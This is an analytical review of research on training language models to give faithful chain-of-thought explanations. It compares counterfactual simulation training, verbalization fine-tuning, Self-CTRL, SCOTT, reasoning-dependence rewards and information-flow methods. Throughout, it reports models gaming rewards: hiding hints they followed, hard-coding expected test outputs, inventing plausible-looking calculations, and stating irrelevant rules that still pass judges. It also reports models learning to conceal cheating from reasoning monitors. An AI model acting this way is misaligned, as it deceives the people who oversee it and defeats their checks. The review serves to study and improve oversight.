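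This explanation earns the full reward because it contains the word "colleague". But a reader would conclude that the model reached "maybe" independently and the colleague happened to agree. Nothing in the explanation suggests the answer would have been different without the colleague.

The opposite mistake also occurs. In another example, inserting "educated" before "people" changed Qwen's answer from "yes" to "no". The trained model explained that the original sentence contains no information about anyone's education level. This explanation identifies the reason for the change, but it earned 0 because it doesn't contain the word "educated". A language model could judge whether an explanation mentions the inserted idea more sensibly than a word search can, but it would take more compute and make its own errors.

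Cheah and colleagues checked whether the models had learned to copy large parts of the prompt, which would guarantee a mention of the insertion, and found no significant increase in copying. The explanations did get shorter, especially when they left out the insertion. A short explanation is less likely to contain a non-influential word by accident, so the reward favors brevity. Shorter explanations also give the reader less context, and nothing in the reward offsets that.

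### Labels that lag behind the model

Cheah and colleagues decide which insertions are influential before training starts and never update these labels, even though training can change the model's answers. Suppose one label in ten is wrong by the end of training, equally often in each direction. An explanation method that perfectly described the current model would have a correlation of only 0.80 with the old labels. A method that had just learned the old labels would have a correlation of 1.00 with them and 0.80 with the model's current behaviour, so a developer who tested only against the old labels would choose this less accurate method.

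The paper is unclear about which labels its evaluation uses. According to one passage, the evaluation compares explanations with the trained model's current answers, but according to another, both training and evaluation use the original model's answers. If the first is right, the score could improve partly because the model's answers drifted toward the old labels, as Cheah and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the gain would then come from changed behaviour instead of better disclosure. They didn't measure this drift.

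Updating the labels shouldn't take much compute. Training on 6,000 examples requires 96,000 explanations, while relabelling them requires only 12,000 short answers. Each run took about 60 hours on a single consumer graphics card, so a developer could relabel the data several times. Keeping the two classes balanced is harder, because the developer has to find new insertions if many of the old ones stop changing the answer.

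### Rewriting reasoning that misleads an observer

Hase and Potts avoid both the word search and the fixed labels. Their method, *Counterfactual Simulation Training*, rewards a chain of thought if it helps a simulator predict the model's answer to another question. With planted cues, it works like this:

1. A program adds a cue to a question with two possible answers. The same question without the cue serves as the counterfactual input.
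2. The model reasons about each version and answers it.
3. The simulator reads the cued question with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts its answer to the version without the cue. It also makes a prediction without seeing the reasoning.
4. If the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it to state plainly whether the cue mattered. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a text from which the simulator predicts correctly.
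5. Training makes the good reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to six rounds, so the labels follow the model's behaviour. Leaving out a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite, the loss is

loss = −R × ln p(good reasoning and answer) − λ × R × ln(1 − p(bad reasoning and answer))

The second part is an *unlikelihood loss*, which grows as the model gives the bad text a higher probability. For example, with R at 1 and λ at 0.4, the value Hase and Potts use, a single bad token adds 0.92 to the loss if its probability is 0.90, and 0.28 if its probability is 0.50. But the formula applies to whole texts, and any particular text of more than a hundred words has a probability of almost zero, so the second part would hardly affect the loss unless the program computes it token by token. That might be why Hase and Potts saw little difference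 between λ values of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

The weight R is 5 when the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so training concentrates on those cases.

In one of their examples, the question is how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. A comment in the prompt marks "four times as much" as the correct answer, although the pull would only double. Before training, gpt-oss-120b chose "four times", and its reasoning stated only that this was the correct answer. After training, its reasoning included that the force would double and that the comment seemed physically wrong, but it still chose the marked answer. From this reasoning, the simulator can tell that the model would answer "twice as much" without the comment.

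The answer is still wrong because Hase and Potts train the model only to reveal the influence of cues, not to ignore them. In this case, the model also writes in its reasoning that it must not show the note, so a person who saw only the final answer wouldn't know about it. The method helps someone who reads the chain of thought, though whether developers should train on that text at all is disputed.

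### Why rewriting beats sampling

Rewriting solves the problem of a group in which every explanation fails, because the rewriter produces an admission of a cue's influence almost every time. Reinforcement learning can reward an admission only when the model happens to make one. On general-knowledge questions from MMLU, training with rewritten reasoning reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours. Reinforcement learning with eight samples per question took more than ten hours to reach the same level.

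The rewritten reasoning also led to better results on cues that hadn't appeared in training, with a G-mean of 81% against about 67%. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting left it at 133. But in Cheah and colleagues' work, reinforcement learning made explanations shorter. Length apparently depends on the reward used, so it is a poor sign of faithfulness.

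Rewriting has a side effect that Cheah and colleagues' loss avoids. The training text includes the answer as well as the reasoning, so training on a text in which the model defers to a professor also teaches it to defer. The weight R makes this worse, because reasoning usually changes the simulator's prediction only when the cue influenced the answer. Hase and Potts found that a weight of 5 kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models, and that a higher weight could increase it. With a lower weight, their influence could fall while the simulator still became more accurate. A developer who wants to avoid making a model more suggestible should start below 5.

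The training data also includes questions without cues, paired with the model's own answers, to keep those answers stable. Accuracy usually changed by no more than one or two points. A small version of the experiment with gpt-oss-20b cost about $6.25 and took two and a half hours. It raised G-mean from 0.47 to 0.82, but it was run only once.

### Planted cues and ordinary changes

Training raised G-mean on planted cues by about 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On SNLI, the simulator detected 12% of influential cues before training and 87% afterwards, while it wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the others as influential. The simulator's accuracy without the reasoning hardly changed, so the improvement came from the reasoning and not from a change in the model's answers. Training on MMLU also helped on other subjects. For gpt-oss-20b, it raised G-mean on medical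 exam questions from 0.25 to 0.72.

Asking for faithful reasoning worked less well than training for it. The best prompt for Qwen3-235B described the simulation test in detail and raised G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 for training. Larger models gained more from training, though they didn't start out better. On unfamiliar cues, the models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both started at 35%, and training raised them to 61% and 70%, respectively.

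Training helped much less with cues against an answer, such as a comment that marks an option as incorrect. It raised G-mean only from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that favour an answer. Yet Qwen3-235B changed its answer because of the negative cues 18% of the time, almost as often as for ordinary cues (22%). The model fitted its training examples perfectly, so it had memorised which admissions to make in those examples without learning when to make them in new ones. Hase and Potts suspect that the negation in these cues is part of the problem.

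They also tried general counterfactuals, where a language model writes a question related to the original. For example, if the original asks whether a man with a backpack who is looking at objects on the ground is hiking, the new question might place him on a mountain trail. They kept only questions on which the simulator and the model being explained disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator couldn't succeed by giving its own answer.

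Here, training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points, and not all of that came from better reasoning. On SNLI, the benefit of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points, and on one set of ethical questions it grew from 1.5 to 3. On another set of ethical questions and on legal questions, the simulator improved because the model's answers had become more consistent, and on MMLU the simulator didn't improve.

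A further experiment suggests why. Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original question to the counterfactual one, so the model had to describe how it would react to a cue it hadn't seen. The trained model could only guess which cue to discuss. It might describe its reaction to a comment in the answer key when the counterfactual contained a professor's opinion. General counterfactuals have the same problem because they can change almost anything about a question, and a model with limited space can't describe its reaction to every possible change.

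Training on cues also didn't carry over to general counterfactuals, nor did training on general counterfactuals carry over to cues. The 35-point gain therefore shows that models can learn to report a particular kind of influence, but not that they have become better at explaining their answers in general. The narrower skill can still help users who care about a certain influence, such as flattery or leaked answers.

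### Admitting a shortcut before learning to exploit it

Cues matter most when following them increases the model's reward. In *reward hacking*, a model earns a high reward in training in a way the developers didn't intend. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reinforcement learning can make models rely more on hints in their prompts without a matching increase in how often they disclose that they used them.

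*Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) proposes preparing for this with *verbalization fine-tuning*, which takes place before reinforcement learning. A language model looks for chains of thought that hide the influence of a cue and rewrites them to mention it, and the original model then trains on the rewritten texts. Turpin and colleagues next train the model with reinforcement learning in a setting where unfamiliar cues point to wrong answers that earn a high reward. They check whether the model's chain of thought mentions the cues' influence when it follows them.

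*Beyond the Black Box*, a 2025 post by Matthew Siegel for the company Scale AI, reports that the method raised transparency from 11% to 94%. As Siegel and Turpin explain, the method doesn't aim to stop models from exploiting the reward. That is reasonable if developers can't remove every flaw from a training environment, since they can at least use a model's admission to work out where to look.

However, the admission rate doesn't measure how often a model admits to using cues that had no effect. Verbalization fine-tuning corrects reasoning that hides an influence, but not reasoning that falsely admits one. Hase and Potts compared it with their own method on gpt-oss-120b using G-mean, which accounts for both mistakes. Verbalization fine-tuning raised G-mean by 5 points. Their method raised it by 27, detecting more of the influential cues with fewer false alarms.

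That comparison isn't quite fair to the older method, because it leaves out the later reinforcement learning that Turpin and colleagues designed the method for. Hase and Potts also didn't combine their own method with training for correct answers. These results don't show whether the more balanced admissions would persist when following a cue earns a reward.

### Stating a rule in advance

Pres and colleagues instead ask the model how it behaves on a class of inputs, and separately observe what it does on an input from that class. The model writes the two responses in separate sessions, so neither can refer to the other. A *consistency score* measures how well the stated rule fits the behaviour.

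Their first experiment uses imaginary coins. Pres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For 50 of the coins, the training data also included the probability. For the other 50 it included only the flips. The model then had to write a short program stating the probability, and reinforcement learning scored the program by

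score = (heads × ln p + tails × ln(1 − p)) ÷ number of flips

where p is the stated probability of heads. If the model's own sequence has 70 heads in 100 flips, stating 0.7 scores −0.611, stating 0.5 scores −0.693 and stating 0.9 scores −0.765. No other statement beats the actual share of heads, so vagueness can't pay here. A model that was free to change its flips could still cheat, by always producing heads and stating 1.0, for a perfect score of 0. Pres and colleagues therefore reward only the stated probability and add a penalty that keeps the flips close to the original ones.

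They trained on 40 of the 50 coins whose probabilities the model had never seen and tested on the remaining ten, where the R² between the stated probability and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. (An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin.) A model trained on the correct probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62. The reward thus worked about as well as training on correct answers, although the comparison uses only ten coins and one random seed.

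The coins are also an unusually favourable case because one number describes the behaviour completely and a formula can check it. Most questions about a model's behaviour have no such number or formula.

### A rule can fit by avoiding the subject

The second experiment is about when the model refuses requests. Llama-3.1-8B describes in two or three sentences how it handles a category of requests, such as those involving personal information, and also responds to a real request from that category. No formula can check whether a response follows a rule written in plain language, so eight "jurors" vote on it. The jurors are copies of the same model, told to judge from different moral standpoints, such as utilitarianism and its opposite. Pres and colleagues hoped the jurors would agree more when the rule was precise than when it was vague.

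Rewarding only the rules, while trying to keep the model's behaviour fixed, made the rules much better predictors of that behaviour. In one test, Gemini-2.5-Flash read each rule and wrote new requests that the model should refuse or accept if the rule was accurate. Before training, the model refused 36% of the requests it should have refused according to the rules. Afterwards, it refused 92%, and it still accepted 99% of the others.

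Part of this gain may come from easier requests. In one example, a user asks for a company policy that gives an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. The untrained model writes the policy, although its stated rule seems to restrict such requests, and all eight jurors find the two inconsistent. After training, the model still writes the policy, but its stated rule for requests about AI capabilities and human control is now that it won't explain how to hack credit card systems or commit suicide. All eight jurors approve, even though their instructions are to reject a rule on a different topic.

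An auditor who reads that rule will write requests about hacking and suicide, which almost any model would refuse. The 92% is then accurate but gives little evidence of how the model handles questions of AI control. Pres and colleagues asked the auditor for borderline cases, which should limit this problem, but even borderline cases for a rule about extreme harms are far from ordinary requests.

Another test used the same 400 borderline requests for every model, so the rule couldn't influence how difficult they were. The Normalized Simulatability Gain, the share of the possible improvement in the auditor's accuracy that an explanation provides, rose from −0.09 to 0.81. The auditor's accuracy without the rule was about 73%, so a gain of 0.81 means the rule raised it to about 95%. This test is better evidence, but a rule that lists only extreme harms would also lead the auditor to predict that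 the model will accept nearly every borderline request. If the model does accept nearly all of them, one sentence saying so would be just as useful.

The strange rule may even be accurate. If the model has no real limits on requests about AI control, then an accurate rule can't describe any. Developers could learn from such a rule where a model is more permissive than they intended, but a user who reads it would need to notice what it leaves out.

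Other failures were easier to spot. In early attempts, the model tended to give the same principle for every category, "be safe", which is consistent with almost any behavior. Pres and colleagues then asked for specific criteria and replaced the single judge with the jury. Qwen3-8B refused so few requests that a vague rule scored about as well as a precise one, so its rules hardly improved. A developer has to make sure that the training data contain both refusals and acceptances, just as Cheah and colleagues need both kinds of insertion.

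### The simulator is part of the reward

Hase and Potts tried several simulators. Rewriting worked with all of them, whether or not the simulator reasoned before predicting, but reinforcement learning gave very weak results with most and needed one that reasoned. The five-fold difference in speed was measured with this simulator, which was more favourable to reinforcement learning.

A simulator can also introduce errors of its own. If it misses a subtle but accurate admission, training will favour a blunt one. The trained models do tend to use a fixed pattern, in which they work out one answer and then say they will defer to someone else. This makes the simulator's task easy, and people can follow it too. But other readers could misinterpret a pattern that works for one simulator.

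The jury in *Self-CTRL* is more worrying, because the jurors have the same weights as the model whose rules they judge. Giving them different moral instructions may not remove their shared blind spots, as their unanimous vote for the irrelevant rule shows. Pres and colleagues also report that small jurors had trouble applying a stated rule instead of their own preferences, and that the signal was noisy. A larger judge from another family would probably help, but it would take more compute.

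Reserving one simulator for evaluation and never using it in training is a sensible precaution. People should also read a sample of the high-scoring explanations, since they would learn more from a few minutes with the rule about credit cards than from its score.

### Changing the behaviour to fit the explanation

*Self-CTRL* can also leave the rule alone and reward the model for obeying it. For the request about the company policy, behaviour training made the model refuse to put an assistant in charge. Pres and colleagues control the mixture with a number λ:

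loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

Updating both the model's explanations and its behaviour creates another way to exploit the reward, because a model that says it refuses every request, and then refuses them all, is perfectly consistent. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues also reward the model for engaging with requests that the rule doesn't forbid, and they continue ordinary instruction training at the same time. Each run took about 24 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

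| What training changed | Simulatability gain | Expected refusals that occurred | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 36% | 1–3% |
| Rules only (λ = 0) | 0.81 | 92% | 3% |
| Both (λ = 0.5) | 0.66 | 91% | 7% |
| Behaviour only (λ = 1) | −0.29 | 62% | 10% |

Behaviour training made the model safer. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, or to 3.5% when training changed both sides. Refusals of harmless requests also increased. Pres and colleagues describe this increase as small, but refusing one ordinary request in ten would be a serious nuisance in a general assistant.

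It is less clear that training a model to follow its stated rules explains anything. A rule that the model reliably follows describes it accurately, even if training made it do so, and users can plan around it. A company that has published a policy may care more about the model following it than about an accurate account of how the model behaved before. But someone whose loan application a model rejected last month wants to know the reason for that decision. Retraining the model to follow its stated criteria makes the explanation true for later applicants, but the reason given to this applicant is still false.

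In this experiment, the model's behaviour didn't match the rules particularly well even after behaviour training. The auditor then predicted the model's responses correctly 78.5% of the time without seeing a rule, up from 73.0% before the training, but only about 72% of the time with the rule. Pres and colleagues point out that the simulatability gain is a harsh measure because explanations can add less when behaviour becomes more predictable. That can explain a gain near zero, but not why the rules made the predictions worse.

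The more likely cause is that the original rules were too vague to direct the behaviour, so the model simply became more cautious. A comparison model supports this explanation. Pres and colleagues trained it to give responses it would endorse, without any stated rule. The auditor predicted this model's behaviour even better (81.5%), and the model also did slightly better in the test with requests written from the rules. Most of the benefit of behaviour training therefore seems to come from general training on the model's own judgements.

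A model that has to act in line with its stated rules may also abandon good strategies that are hard to put into words, and these tests can't measure that loss. Pres and colleagues saw little sign of it on MMLU, where accuracy stayed within about two points, but multiple-choice questions are a weak test for it.

A model's behaviour can change even when developers intend to train only its explanations. This happened on two of Hase and Potts's datasets and may have happened in Cheah and colleagues' experiment. Developers can detect it by checking how many of the model's original answers have changed, and by having the simulator predict with and without the explanations, before and after training. If accuracy rises as much without the explanations as with them, the model has become more predictable but its explanations have not become more informative.

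## Making the answer depend on the written reasoning

A chain of thought can help an observer predict a model's answers even if the model would have given the same answers without writing it. Methods that aim for causal faithfulness train the model so that its answer changes when its reasoning does. People who oversee a model by reading its reasoning benefit from this, because they can learn little about how the model reached an answer from text that did not affect it. They should also be able to correct the answer by fixing a wrong step.

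### Following reasoning to a different answer

*PINTO* (2022) uses two models. A frozen model writes the reasoning, and a second model learns to answer the question with that reasoning as context. During training, a program also damages the reasoning, and the loss grows if the second model still answers confidently. Nobody has to write or mark explanations. On four datasets, *PINTO* reports better accuracy and more faithful use of the reasoning than its baselines. But its penalty has the same weakness as the similar one that pushes predictions toward uniform when a highlight is missing. A model can learn to lower its confidence whenever a text looks damaged without learning to follow an intact one.

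Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *SCOTT*, used coherent reasoning for a wrong answer instead of damaged text. One of their questions is whether black-tailed jackrabbits fear the European wildcat. A large model, the teacher, writes that the wildcat doesn't prey on the jackrabbit, so the answer is no. The teacher then writes another text as though the answer were yes, in which the wildcat is a predator and a threat. A smaller student model learns to write the true reasoning with its answer, and to answer "yes" when it receives the false reasoning:

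loss = −ln p(true reasoning and correct answer) − ln p(wrong answer, given the reasoning for it)

The same question now comes with two different answers, so the student can't fit the training data from the question alone. However, a tag distinguishes the two kinds of example, so on yes-or-no questions the student could ignore the reasoning and give its usual answer without the tag and the opposite answer with it. This shortcut doesn't work on questions with more than two options, because the wrong answer could be any of several.

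The effect is largest on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions. Wang and colleagues replaced half of the tokens in the student's reasoning with random ones and let the student answer. They also gave it the teacher's reasoning for the correct answer:

| Reasoning the student receives | Accuracy, trained on true reasoning only | Accuracy, trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 75.3% | 75.4% |
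| Its own, half of it random | 54.0% | 14.4% |
| The teacher's, for the correct answer | 99.5% | 100.0% |

Scrambling the reasoning lowered the ordinary student's accuracy by 21.3 points and that of the student with extra training by 61.0 points, though the two were equally accurate before. This is a large effect of the reasoning on the answer, but part of it may be simple breakdown, since the second student scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The last row shows that the ordinary student already followed good reasoning, which often gives the answer away. The extra training mainly stopped the student from relying on the question when the reasoning made no sense.

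A student model trained on human-written explanations lost only 1.1 points when half of its reasoning was randomized, so its answers depended little on that reasoning. Wang and colleagues think this happened because the human explanations supported the answers less consistently, so the student learned to produce the two separately.

FRODO, a 2024 method by Debjit Paul and colleagues, combines training on preferences between reasoning texts with a loss that encourages the model to base its answer on the reasoning. All three methods explicitly train the answer to depend on the reasoning. Developers now mostly train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers, which does not explicitly encourage this dependence.

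### What rewards for correct answers do to the reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what this kind of training does to the reasoning. Their *Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR) comes from cutting the reasoning short. The program stops the text after each token, makes the model answer at once, and records the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full reasoning:

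CIR = average over all cut-off points of the divergence between (probability at the cut-off) and (probability after the full reasoning)

The divergence is Jensen–Shannon, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. Suppose the final probability is 0.95. If the answer has a probability of 0.05 throughout the first half of the text and 0.95 after that, CIR is 0.25. If it has a probability of 0.90 from the first word, CIR is about 0.005, because the probability was already close to its final value before the model wrote anything.

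CIR also depends on where in the text the answer becomes likely. If the answer's probability stays at 0.05 until the last tenth of the text, CIR is 0.45, even if everything before that point is filler. A model could therefore raise its score by writing a long preamble.

*Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR) measures whether the written reasoning is clear enough for someone else to follow. (It differs from the sufficiency of a highlight, which is a fall in probability.) A program deletes the model's answer from the reasoning, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, works out an answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if these two answers match and 0 if they don't. Under this formula, neither has to match the original model's answer.

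Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, with 20,000 examples per task, and rewarded only correct answers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18, while SR fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B learned to write only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions, before its solutions to a number puzzle.

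Many of these tasks apparently don't require written reasoning. When Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer directly, it scored about 5 points higher than the model that reasoned first on tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15. On tasks where either measure ended high, the model that reasoned first scored 18 points higher. Low CIR and SR on the easy tasks therefore mean that the reasoning was unnecessary, not that training failed, and anyone who read that reasoning as an account of how the model found the answer would be wrong.

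Harder problems gave better results. On the most difficult level of MATH, a set of competition problems, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56. But the reasoning can still be wrong. One problem asks for the area of the region between the lines y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|, which is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area. A reader can follow this reasoning to the correct answer, and the answer may well depend on it, even though it describes the wrong shape.

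### Putting dependence in the reward

A few good examples before reinforcement learning helped a great deal. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, had o3-mini write out solutions as if for a student, and fine-tuned the model on the reasoning without the answers. They then continued with the usual reward. These are the approximate scores at the end:

| Examples of reasoning | CIR | SR |
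|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose too, from about 0.3 without examples to between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets. Without examples, the model probably could not find useful reasoning on these tasks, so the reward for correct answers had nothing to reinforce.

The other approach needs no examples. It adds one of the measures to the reward:

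reward = score for the answer + weight × CIR (or SR)

To save compute, the program estimates CIR from ten cut-off points instead of one per token. Adding either measure to the reward with a weight of 1 raised that measure and usually the other too. The model trained on only the ordinary reward improved faster at the start, but by the end of training the difference in accuracy was almost zero. Three more CIR runs with a slightly lower weight gave similar results. SR had only one run, because every score requires paid calls to GPT-4o-mini, and a single run could have missed a small loss of accuracy.

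A model could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, because the question itself would then be redundant. Yu and colleagues checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question before scoring, and by that standard most of the improvement appears to be real. Their samples of the trained models' reasoning are less reassuring. In one task, the model has to find the minimum number of swaps that will make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The model trained on CIR writes two lists of about 20 three-digit numbers that have no basis in the problem, then concludes that the answer is 557. The model trained on SR counts ten swaps for each of two patterns, then concludes that the minimum is −1.

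Both texts could earn high rewards. If the answer 557 becomes likely only after the invented lists, CIR is high. A reader of the other text would conclude "10" with or without the question, so SR could be 1 although the model answered −1. These are single examples from tasks that the models hadn't mastered, and judges found that training on either measure made concrete steps and calculations more common overall. But neither measure penalises a calculation that looks concrete but is made up.

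### A doubtful cure for rigid reasoning

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, view reinforcement learning more favourably, concluding that it is what makes models use their reasoning. They deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. When the models classified sentences from film reviews, the answer changed after 0.1% of deletions for GPT-5.4 and 88% for o4-mini.

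The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode. Basu and Chakraborty classed it as not trained this way based on its behavior, but that behavior is what they set out to explain. The two DeepSeek models they count as trained with reinforcement learning are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on a larger model's reasoning. They also cite work by Yunseok Han and colleagues in which rewards for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

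Some of the scores look like measurement errors. After each deletion, the model is given the review again with the remaining sentences and chooses between two classes. When o4-mini was given the review and a single sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time, while random guessing would repeat it half the time. Most likely, many replies were empty or unreadable and the program counted them as different answers. The program also misread news topics, which gave Claude Opus a score of 73% for necessary sentences. The corrected figure is 3.5%.

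Low scores also need careful interpretation, because reasoning often repeats its evidence. Two independent lines of reasoning are enough to produce a score as low as GPT-5.4's, since deleting either one leaves the other, although Basu and Chakraborty reply that the model would need about a thousand. The low scores on sentiment are still believable, because a capable model can classify a short review without writing anything, and Yu and colleagues found the same on tasks that didn't need reasoning.

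The proposed fix, LC-CoSR, drops a random step from the reasoning during training and rewards the model if its answer changes. Basu and Chakraborty tried it on one 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 200 arithmetic problems, and did not measure faithfulness afterwards. They report a higher average reward than for other methods (−0.13 against −0.34), but the methods used different training signals, so the averages may not be comparable.

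LC-CoSR also has a "formal safety certificate", which requires a divergence between the answers with and without the dropped step to stay above −0.05. Such a divergence is never negative, so the requirement is always met. The measured value was 0.0000035, which if anything suggests that dropping a step made almost no difference to the answer. Even with better evidence, a model that checks its result by another method would lose reward, because its answer would survive the loss of either calculation.

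### Restricting the direct route from prompt to answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) keeps the reward the same but changes how the model learns from it. When a model writes its answer, it can draw on the prompt directly as well as on its reasoning. If the prompt contains a professor's guess that is usually right, training strengthens the guess's direct influence on the answer, and the model never has to mention the guess in its reasoning. Jia and colleagues tried four ways to weaken that direct influence. All four apply only during weight updates, so the model still has access to the whole prompt when it writes.

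| Method | What changes during the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer's tokens can't attend to the prompt |
| Gradient mask | They can attend to it, but training doesn't strengthen those links |
| CoT Gradient | Only the positions of the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the weights |
| FACT | The program disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, and the model learns to cope |

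The two masks are incompatible with the fast attention code that large models rely on, and the resources they need grow with the square of the text's length. Jia and colleagues found them impractical for a model with 7 billion parameters on long mathematical reasoning. CoT Gradient and FACT don't have this problem.

In their arithmetic experiment, they trained Gemma3-1B on problems with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor guessed 48", that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training brought accuracy to about 75%, the same as copying the hint would. The model followed wrong hints more and more often but rarely mentioned them. With each of the four methods, the hinted number appeared in the reasoning much more often. CoT Gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the hint was wrong.

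To find out which text the answer depended on, Jia and colleagues changed the hinted number either in the prompt or in the reasoning, and measured how far the answer's probabilities moved:

score = (shift from the reasoning − shift from the prompt) ÷ (shift from the reasoning + shift from the prompt)

If changing the reasoning produces a shift of 0.6 and changing the prompt produces a shift of 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the prompt matters more than the reasoning. The score became increasingly negative during ordinary training but stayed near or above zero with the two masks and CoT Gradient. FACT had a less consistent effect.

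In the code experiment, Gemma3-4B had to repair faulty programs, and the reward depended only on tests the model could see. Every version learned to pass nearly all of those tests but passed only about 32% of the hidden ones. The model had often written a table of the expected outputs instead of a working program. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never contained this table, and the gradient mask didn't help. The table appeared in the reasoning much more often with the other three methods, most consistently with CoT Gradient. A model with 12 billion parameters gave similar results.

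Finally, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only when testing it. On problems without hints, CoT Gradient was as accurate as ordinary training. It didn't make the model better at resisting wrong hints, but when the model followed one, its reasoning was more likely to show that it had. This is encouraging because the model hadn't trained on any hints, so it couldn't have learned a stock phrase for admitting that it had used one.

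All four methods restrict the route from prompt to answer less strictly than the table may suggest. As the model writes its reasoning, it builds an internal representation of each token, which can contain information from the prompt that never appears in the words. Even if the model can attend only to the reasoning when it answers, it still has access to these representations. Jia and colleagues partly address this by having a separate model predict the answer from the reasoning text. Its predictions became more certain with their methods, so more of the information was in the words.

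### Dependence without disclosure

Suppose a prompt asks for 6 × 9 and adds that a professor guessed 48. The model writes "6 × 9 = 48, so the answer is 48." If someone changes the reasoning to "6 × 9 = 54", the model answers 54. The answer depends entirely on the written reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't mention the professor. A reader would think the model had multiplied wrong and would have no reason to look for a hint.

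Jia and colleagues recognise that an answer can depend on reasoning that leaves out something important. They therefore also ask that the reasoning determine the answer, and that the prompt add no further information about the answer once the reasoning is known. But the reasoning with "6 × 9 = 48" has both properties too. The professor's guess influenced the reasoning, which then produced the answer, and their methods encourage this route. Blocking the direct route from prompt to answer does not stop a cue from biasing the reasoning.

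Jia and colleagues' main count of mentions on arithmetic doesn't distinguish this case from an honest admission, because it checks only whether the reasoning contains the hinted number. It would include "6 × 9 = 48", as well as a correct calculation whenever the hint is right. In the mathematics experiment, the implicit count covers only answers that match the hint, so if it uses the same definition, it will include any reasoning that states its own result. This count reached about 90% with CoT Gradient. Jia and colleagues also counted explicit mentions of the hint, which held steady with CoT Gradient and declined with ordinary training. This result is more modest but is better evidence of disclosure.

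The code experiment has a similar ambiguity. In the published example, the reasoning contains complaints about edge cases or wrong ranges, then the phrase "a corrected version", and then the table of expected outputs. A programmer who reads the code will see the trick, but the sentences around it describe a repair. The same table appears in the final program, so a reviewer could find it without reading the reasoning.

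Testing for disclosure therefore requires changing the prompt, as insertion tests do. Rewards for disclosing a cue are based on such tests, but they don't guarantee that the answer depends on the written reasoning. A developer who wants both disclosure and dependence has to train and test for both.

### Should developers train on the chain of thought at all?

Many of these methods compute a score from the reasoning and train the model to raise that score. Critics object that this training can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well but doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. People who later read the reasoning to check on the model could then be misled.

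Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned in 2025 that if a grader penalises reasoning about cheating, a model can learn to leave the cheating out of its reasoning and continue to cheat. The model is still rewarded for passing the tests, so hiding the cheating lets it avoid the penalty and keep the reward. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that it keeps automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during training. Because no grader has directly shaped the reasoning, a monitor can use it to look for problems that the developers didn't anticipate.

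However, reasoning can become less informative even when it isn't graded. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, no grader saw the reasoning, but it still lost much of its connection to the answer on nearly half of the tasks. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, ordinary training also led models to follow hints and exploit tests without mentioning that they did so. A reward for correct answers doesn't train a model to preserve reasoning that it doesn't need.

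The objection applies more to some methods of training the reasoning than to others. Jia and colleagues mostly avoid it, because no grader reads the text and the reward stays the same. CIR measures only the text's effect on the model's own answer, although the invented lists of numbers show that a model can satisfy it with nonsense. The objection applies more to SR, which rewards whatever one particular reader can follow. Hase and Potts also use a reader, but theirs has to predict how the model behaves on another question, so reasoning that sounds innocent but hides a cue loses reward.

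Much probably depends on whether the two rewards conflict. If a model is rewarded for passing the tests and penalised for admitting to a trick, training favours concealment. If the admission is rewarded or carries no penalty, the model gains nothing by hiding the trick. That second arrangement is hard to maintain, because developers want admissions in order to stop the behaviour. Once they penalise the tricks a model admits to, the model benefits from hiding them again, unless developers have another way to detect them.

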